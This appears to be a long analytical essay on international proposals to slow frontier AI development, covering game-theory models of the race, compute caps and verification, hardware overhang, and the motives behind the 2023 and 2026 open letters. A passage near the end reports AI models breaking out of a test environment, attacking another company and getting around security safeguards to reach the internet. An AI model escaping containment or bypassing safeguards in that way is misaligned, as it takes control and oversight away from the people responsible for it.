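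A simple game shows why a state may race even if it wants AI development to slow worldwide. Two states, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the idea to AI.

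An agreement can change the outcome by making it costly to cheat. Suppose that inspectors detect secret racing with probability *p*, and that a state they catch loses *F*. Cheating on a partner that slows is then worth 4 − *pF* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Slowing is stable only if

4 − *pF* < 3, which means *pF* > 1.

If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty of a little over 1.1 is enough to deter cheating. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, which is more than anything at stake in the table.

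No world government exists to collect such a penalty. The most obvious punishment is for the other state to start racing too, which would cut the cheating state's payoff from 4 to 1. The penalty is then 3, and inspectors need a better than one-in-three chance of catching the cheat to deter it. Gan solved a similar game in which a lone racer gets 3.2, two states that pause get 2.5 each, two racers get 1.0 each and a state that pauses alone gets 0.6. In that game, a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough.

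This result should encourage anyone who doubts that inspectors could see everything, but it only means that a state that cheats would lose more than it gains, on average. A state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time, and a government that could not survive another state cheating successfully even once would want much better odds.

### If racing could ruin the winner too

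The first table treats winning the race as a prize. Now suppose both states believe that racing could lead to a loss of control that would hurt everyone, including the winner. Let the expected loss be 2 for each state whenever anyone races:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If one state slows, the other now gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing, so neither has a reason to cheat, even without inspectors. Any expected loss above 1 has this effect. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, which gives it −1 instead of −2. It is therefore stable for both to slow or for both to race. With these numbers, a state should slow if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

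In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma. They start from assumptions that advocates of racing share. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to fight to prevent it, and that losing control of such a powerful system would also be very dangerous. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer cooperation. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects that label. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) concluded more cautiously that adding such risks to a model of the race could create the conditions for cooperation.

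Roussel and colleagues worked out how bad a catastrophe would have to be. In their game a state either pauses or races, and if a racing state wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The value of a safe win is 1, and *C* is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. For two equally capable states, a joint pause is stable when

*C* ≥ ½ × (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. In a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in the trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. With more uncertainty (σ = 0.2), the two thresholds fall to about 0.8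 and 2.2.

Extinction would presumably be far more than 8.9 times as bad for a state as victory would be good. But the model generously assumes that a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first and, if it does, faces no risk. The game also has only two players, who choose once. Governments, moreover, act on the danger they perceive. As evidence that they increasingly perceive it, Roussel and colleagues cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new government safety institutes, none of which limited development. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

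In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and signed a joint statement warning that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They asked governments to register models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centres, and define "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

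The statement is a partial answer to the question about China. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, convened the meeting with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Four of the nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions, so leading researchers there shared the fear that a trust dilemma depends on. But they did not ask for a pause, and they could not commit the Chinese government to one. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

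Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. A state that thinks a second racer would make catastrophe much more likely may not carry out its threat to resume racing. When Gan's game uses the model's 80 percent risk from a race, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after catching the other side cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. The problem would be worst between a state convinced of the danger and a rival that was not.

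### Counting chips and watching researchers

Frontier training is hard to hide. In 2025 Anthropic expected to need 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2028, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of Kokotajlo's proposals, estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare to one another, and that the first equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion.

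Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same cap Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the cap would be lower than what companies were already using.

To enforce these limits, member states would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, spies and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones.

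Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a generous figure, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. It could, however, pass 10²² unmonitored in about a week.

A fixed compute limit allows more capable AI as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is too little to require monitoring. They therefore want to prohibit research into better algorithms for frontier AI as well. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and that states could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions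 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from this draft agreement and examines how inspectors might check compliance with such a ban. It leaves open which research should be prohibited.

OpenAI had anticipated some of this in May 2023. In the post where it suggested a speed limit and inspectors, it also warned that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. The two positions are compatible, because inspectors can find a few enormous data centres now, but a permanent stop would have to cover ever smaller computers as costs fell. Scher and colleagues accept that dangerous training could eventually move to consumer machines and that monitoring those would be wrong. They propose monitoring a limited number of researchers instead, which would still be surveillance, but of far fewer people.

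Kokotajlo's group would make frontier research public. When one reader objected that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy keeps a dangerous discovery from spreading, but it also hides evidence that people outside the laboratories need.

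### Chips that improve during a pause

Hassabis raised another objection, known as hardware overhang. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a pause, so progress would jump when the pause ended. He imagined a ten-year moratorium after which a gifted teenager would have the power of a data centre on a home computer. He said that a handful of leading developers know one another today, but that after such a moratorium the world would depend on "random actors".

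The size of the jump depends on how fast hardware improves. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $3 million, and many more groups could afford it.

Gan found that the problem starts long before a pause ends. If compute doubles every six months, a state that begins to cheat later in the pause has more compute and catches up sooner. A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, compared with 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 if it starts after two. The other side therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to its members.

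In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible even at the start. If both states verifiably do the same amount of safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. These dates depend on values Gan chose for the example and on the assumption that even a temporary lead would be decisive. In the example, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first.

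Overhang is a strong objection to stopping training while leaving hardware alone. It is a weaker objection to a rate limit, because developers use some of the new compute each year. States could also restrict the supply of chips. Alternatively, as Kokotajlo's group proposes, they could build new data centres in third countries or fit them with kill switches that the rival controls, so that either side could remove the extra compute if the agreement collapsed. Hassabis's scenario also assumes that hardware would improve as fast without frontier AI as with it. The largest American technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many of those clusters are meant for the training that a ban would stop, so a ban would probably discourage some of that investment.

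### What a slower world would give up

Ng thought a pause would do harm by delaying products that help people in education and health care. LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared AI to the printing press. He said the Ottoman Empire suppressed printing and became an intellectual backwater, while Europe got the Enlightenment. But he also said printing had helped bring about a couple of hundred years of religious wars. The argument for slowing AI is about a catastrophe that, unlike those wars, nobody would survive.

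The draft agreement would leave existing models in use and exempt specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars. Members would give up whatever more capable general systems might have achieved during the delay. Much of that benefit would still reach humanity later, but a patient who dies before a cure exists loses it altogether. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much risk it removes, which the surveys of researchers cannot establish.

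Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks, including harm to America's technological lead, losses to industry and financial markets, and the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course could put between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman likewise count damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of a race, along with war between great powers. Both comparisons are with a race that ends in superintelligence, so a reader who thinks AI will level off well before then would see very little benefit in return for the surveillance.

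### How an agreement would end

Most people who want to limit frontier AI do not want the limits to be permanent. Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement in force until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of that might include years of success in safety research, a consensus that safety methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would make the decisions. These two countries would have to persuade or pressure nearly every other country into joining, because if only they took part, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

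Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked what should bring such an agreement to an end. None of the treaties Finke examined, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once its purpose is achieved. Such conditions are hard to write. An expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Expert approval would depend more closely on the risk, but governments may not want to leave the decision to a panel.

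Finke recommends capping training compute for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. The plan assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that a few non-member states have some ability to build frontier AI, and that no member can switch off another's data centres. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if a non-member began to build one.

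If the members could not agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. An extension would also need their agreement, so a government that wanted to race again would only have to refuse and wait for the cap to end.

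## Why company leaders and researchers signed

A government considering such an agreement has to decide how far to trust the people who recommend it, and in 2023 some of them ran the companies the agreement would restrict. In May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, then kept building the kind of system they had warned about. Critics soon accused them of having motives other than safety.

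A signature is good evidence of worry only if people who aren't worried probably wouldn't sign. Suppose that nine in ten executives who fear a catastrophe would sign a one-sentence warning, and that six in ten who don't fear one would also sign, to look responsible. A signature then multiplies the odds that an executive is worried by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Suppose also that three in ten of the worried executives would delay a profitable product, but only one in twenty of the others would. A delay then multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. These figures are invented, but they show why a company's conduct is better evidence of its leaders' worry than their signatures are.

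### Four motives and what they predict

| Motive | What the person would do |
|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Accept real costs alone, and support rules that hurt their own company |
| Wish for a rule that binds rivals too | Keep building until others stop, but support strict checks on everyone, themselves included |
| Regulatory capture | Ask for licences that small competitors can't afford, and lobby against rules that would cost their own company much |
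| Publicity | Sign texts that commit them to nothing, stress how powerful their products are, and lose interest once action costs money |

Even a sincere chief executive may keep building if she thinks that stopping alone would let a more careless company take the lead, so continued building is poor evidence of bad faith. Her response to a specific rule that would bind her own company is better evidence.

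In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in June 2023 and cast the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. But one person can sincerely support a rule and also profit from it, and a rule can be good for the public whoever profits from it.

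### Who signed what in 2023

Musk and Emad Mostaque signed the pause letter. Neither had a language model near GPT-4's level, so a pause would have stopped OpenAI and left them free to catch up. Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter's date. He announced it in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. In April, Mostaque's Stability AI published language models much smaller than GPT-4, which the pause would have allowed.

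Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose laboratories would have had to stop, signed only the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which required nothing of them. So none of these five leaders signed a text that would have harmed his own company much. The investor Jaan Tallinn's signature is better evidence of sincerity, because he had led an early funding round for Anthropic and signed a letter that would have restricted it.

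Altman and Musk warned about AI before either had a chatbot to advertise or a lead to protect, so their fear was probably real. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk had called AI a danger in 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million the following year. But their fear led both men to start AI companies, so a government can infer little from it about whether they would accept a limit.

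### The charge of regulatory capture

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license any project above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus warned of rules that would do little for safety but burden small companies so heavily that only large ones could comply. Altman said he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects.

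Who is right depends on which training runs need a licence. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in testing and paperwork. That adds 2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar run and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million run, so a law that requires a licence for both protects the large company from smaller competitors. If only billion-dollar runs need a licence, the small company pays nothing for one until it attempts a run of that size, when the licence adds only 2 percent to the cost.

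OpenAI was less keen on rules for the products it already sold. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. OpenAI argued in a paper sent to officials in September 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that brings strict legal duties. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

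Someone who thinks that current models are fairly safe but future ones may be deadly could sincerely take both positions. Someone could also take both to look responsible without giving anything up, because the rules they support always apply later.

In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Ng told an Australian newspaper that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. LeCun had an interest too, since his employer, Meta, gave its models away and stood to lose from licensing.

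A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a better test of whether the largest developers wanted rules mainly to keep competitors out. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have left small companies alone. Developers who mainly wanted to block competitors would have had little reason to fight the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, although xAI was training very large models by then. The governor vetoed it.

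OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the charge that it sought regulation to shut out competitors. It fits a milder criticism, that the company supported the idea of regulation but resisted specific proposals. Musk, who had given up nothing by signing in 2023, supported a rule that would have bound his own company.

### What early signatories told two MIT students

Researchers had less to gain from a pause than Musk did. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of them why they had signed. The students sent 143 emails to the pause letter's first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, asking for a 30-minute interview and offering a questionnaire to people with less time. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews. The respondents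 lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a small research company, doubted that any of them had expected one. Several disliked the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

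The signatories wanted to draw attention to the subject, but they had different audiences in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures alone would change nothing. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

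Signing publicized a cause, and few of these signatories had a product to sell. All of them thought AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 and would have given up powerful AI over even a 1 percent chance of extinction. Perilli, by contrast, did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Most did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs, which also concerned the letter's harshest critics among the ethicists.

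Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and they warn readers that the sample is very small. About three-quarters of their emails led to no contribution, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. MIT is overrepresented. Every interviewee approved how the paper presents them, which guards against misquotation but also lets them make their motives look better. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after a month of public argument over whether a pause was possible, when signatories could easily say they had never expected one.

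Even so, the findings are enough to show that the number of names on the letter does not measure support for a pause. They are little help in understanding the motives of Altman or Musk, whose position was so different.

### How fast researchers wanted AI to develop

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never sign a letter. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Roussel and colleagues cite the extinction estimates from this survey. Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally.

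About 35 percent of respondents chose slower progress, including 5 percent who wanted it much slower. Another 27 percent preferred the current speed, and 38 percent wanted faster progress. The question removed the fear of losing to a rival, the most common argument against a pause, and still no majority favored slowing down. The field had no common position for the letter to represent. About 15 percent of those invited took part, so the exact shares are uncertain.

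The answers date from before models could do much of their developers' work. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey asked roughly 1,000 AI experts in the United States about regulation rather than speed. More than half worried that the government would do too little, and far fewer worried that it would do too much.

### Calls from inside the companies in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society. Amodei agreed, but he saw no enforceable way to slow down while China was building the same technology at a similar speed. He thought that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between themselves. Amodei wanted a rule that would bind his rivals, and the one he proposed for China would not bind his own company.

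Amodei also published a long essay that month about the dangers of powerful AI. Quartz called it a threat assessment that also "reads as a positioning statement", because a warning about enormous power advertises the company building it. Nearly any warning from a developer has this side effect, so the effect alone does not show whether the developer's main purpose was to warn or to advertise.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. It also warned that AI might soon build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, without meaningful human oversight.

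The following Monday, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in the same post they described building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's main goals. Such a system is the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both expected to sell shares to the public that year.

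### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", they wrote, but competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

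The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to check that everyone did. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and they named no threshold, date or treaty. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The Future of Life Institute had demanded a halt in 2023 without any means of checking it, whereas the employees of 2026 wanted the means of checking first and left open whether anyone would use them.

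*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from the first evening, with 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day. Amodei, Pachocki, several of Anthropic's co-founders and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. Time noted that no Meta employees had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Victoria Krakovna of Google, who had signed the 2023 treaty letter, also signed this much weaker text.

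Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly supports the statement, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. He also quotes a count, based on LinkedIn figures, showing that 9.8 percent of all staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI division. Many of those who did not sign may never have been asked.

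Both companies supported the text, so their staff risked little by signing it, and their signatures are weaker evidence than a protest against an employer would be. Still, 267 people on the first evening's list signed anonymously. They gained no publicity, and some presumably thought that using their names could hurt them.

O'Callahan, a Google engineer and named signatory, answered the sceptics in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that people who alleged hype or regulatory capture were partly afraid to believe that things were so serious. His account of colleagues he knows is useful testimony, but his explanation of the sceptics' motives could be used to dismiss any criticism, including correct criticism. Sincere employees can also be useful to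 a company with other motives, as Yandle's Baptists were to the bootleggers.

Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the opposite complaint. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the statement soft-pedalled and said that "emerging risks" was vague enough to cover both a model breaking out of a test environment and the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worth it because it brought in more signatories. The Center for AI Safety had also accepted vague wording to gain signatories in 2023, so the signatures on its statement are just as hard to interpret.

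### A dare, and what the companies did

Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August there was still no formal agreement to slow down, though other company leaders had endorsed Hassabis's plan for a body to test frontier models. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He also acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

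Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz also wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter. Amodei limited his own proposal, writing that the democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead.

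He also wanted the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Competitors who agree to release products more slowly may be breaking that law, so a real slowdown might need an exemption, though a cartel would also need one.

David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, publicly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

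OpenAI had already paused some training in July, after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. In September it delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market debut, saying the company had too much safety work to do. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Both interruptions in training followed security failures that would have embarrassed any company, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's convictions than an unforced delay would be.

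Anthropic announced a delay of that kind on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had put off the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

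Anthropic met Sacks's standard. A company that wanted only publicity or protection from competitors would probably not have accepted a six-week delay. But outsiders have mainly Amodei's word for the delay and the reasons for it, and the company also had investors to consider. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

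Amodei also asked for a law with five parts, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. This gap is what one would expect from a company that will accept a strict rule only if its competitors have to follow it too.

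Sacks called the plan regulatory capture and argued that compliance would cost small model builders more than large laboratories, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei had proposed the rules for frontier companies, so the objection again depends on which companies the law would cover. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* supports the charge better. It reports that the three companies were planning to launch their own safety standards body without government oversight. They may have been doing what they could without a federal law, but if legislators later adopt the body's standards, the regulated companies will have written their own rules.

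People who wanted a treaty found Amodei too timid. He still described pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objected that the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Investors did not treat six weeks as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price the week before, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

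## The objection that extinction talk hides present harms

Many researchers who studied the harms AI was already causing thought the 2023 letters focused on the wrong dangers. They argued that talk of extinction made those present harms easier to ignore. The pause letter angered them most, partly because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had cited their work to support it.

### Ethics and safety

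AI ethicists mostly work on systems already in use, whose harms include wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, according to Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Ethicists can investigate these harms directly, for example by comparing how often a tenant-screening program rejects Black and white applicants with similar finances.

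Researchers in AI safety ask whether people could lose control of much more capable systems. Nobody had built such a system by 2023, so these researchers relied on theory, forecasts and the faults of existing models. If they studied the same tenant-screening program, they would be more interested in whether a far more capable successor might deceive the people running it.

Many safety researchers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out which actions do the most good. Ethicists objected that this approach favours whatever people can measure and neglects other moral traditions, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). They also thought safety researchers concentrated on long-term projections and overlooked how society shapes AI. Some ethicists called their opponents "X-riskers" or "doomers".

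### The footnote

The Future of Life Institute opened its letter by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The supporting footnote cited both Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a founding text of AI safety, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

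The 2021 paper gives little support to that sentence. Its title compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together by probability without understanding them. The four researchers warned about the energy large models use, the prejudices the models absorb from training text, and readers who mistake fluent text for evidence of a mind. They recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost first, documenting training data carefully, and looking for research directions "beyond ever larger language models" (quoted in Wertheim, *AI as Symptom and Dream*). Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over the paper.

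Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that citing researchers meant claiming only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. That is a poor defence, because the sentence was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, an idea the four researchers regarded as hype.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI also cited, agreed with parts of the letter but disliked how FLI had used her research. She had argued that AI in wide use could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse. Her work belongs to both fields because it treats present systems as a possible contributor to existential risk.

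### What the four researchers wrote

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, published the statement.

They objected first to FLI's language. They wrote that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and make them sound like people (reproduced in Axbom, 2023). Users then trust a chatbot's answers too readily, and the public blames the machine for what a company has done. The four wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

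FLI had also left out the harms that mattered most to them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list:

- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a few companies
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages people's sources of information
- the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality

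The four blamed FLI's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. They described FLI as aligned with a vision of space colonies and "trillions of digital people". Longtermism may explain some of FLI's interests, but that does not answer the argument about extinction. If AI killed everyone in 2040, most of the victims would be people alive today, so people can object to extinction without valuing digital people.

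Their complaint about language is stronger but also inconclusive. The argument that developers may lose control depends on what a system does, and a program without a mind can still do damage its operators cannot stop.

They wanted rules that required transparency and accountability and prevented exploitative labour. Companies would have to make clear when media was synthetic, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output. They agreed with FLI that watermarks help people tell real media from artificial, and noted that they had proposed such measures in 2021. But they rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever AI companies choose to build. In their view the race to larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", so governments could change it.

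They also wanted the people AI affects most, including migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say. Few such people were among FLI's first signatories. Wertheim counted one woman among the first twenty names and, among the first hundred, one person at an African institution, one from India and nobody from South America. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

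### Kapoor and Narayanan's alternatives

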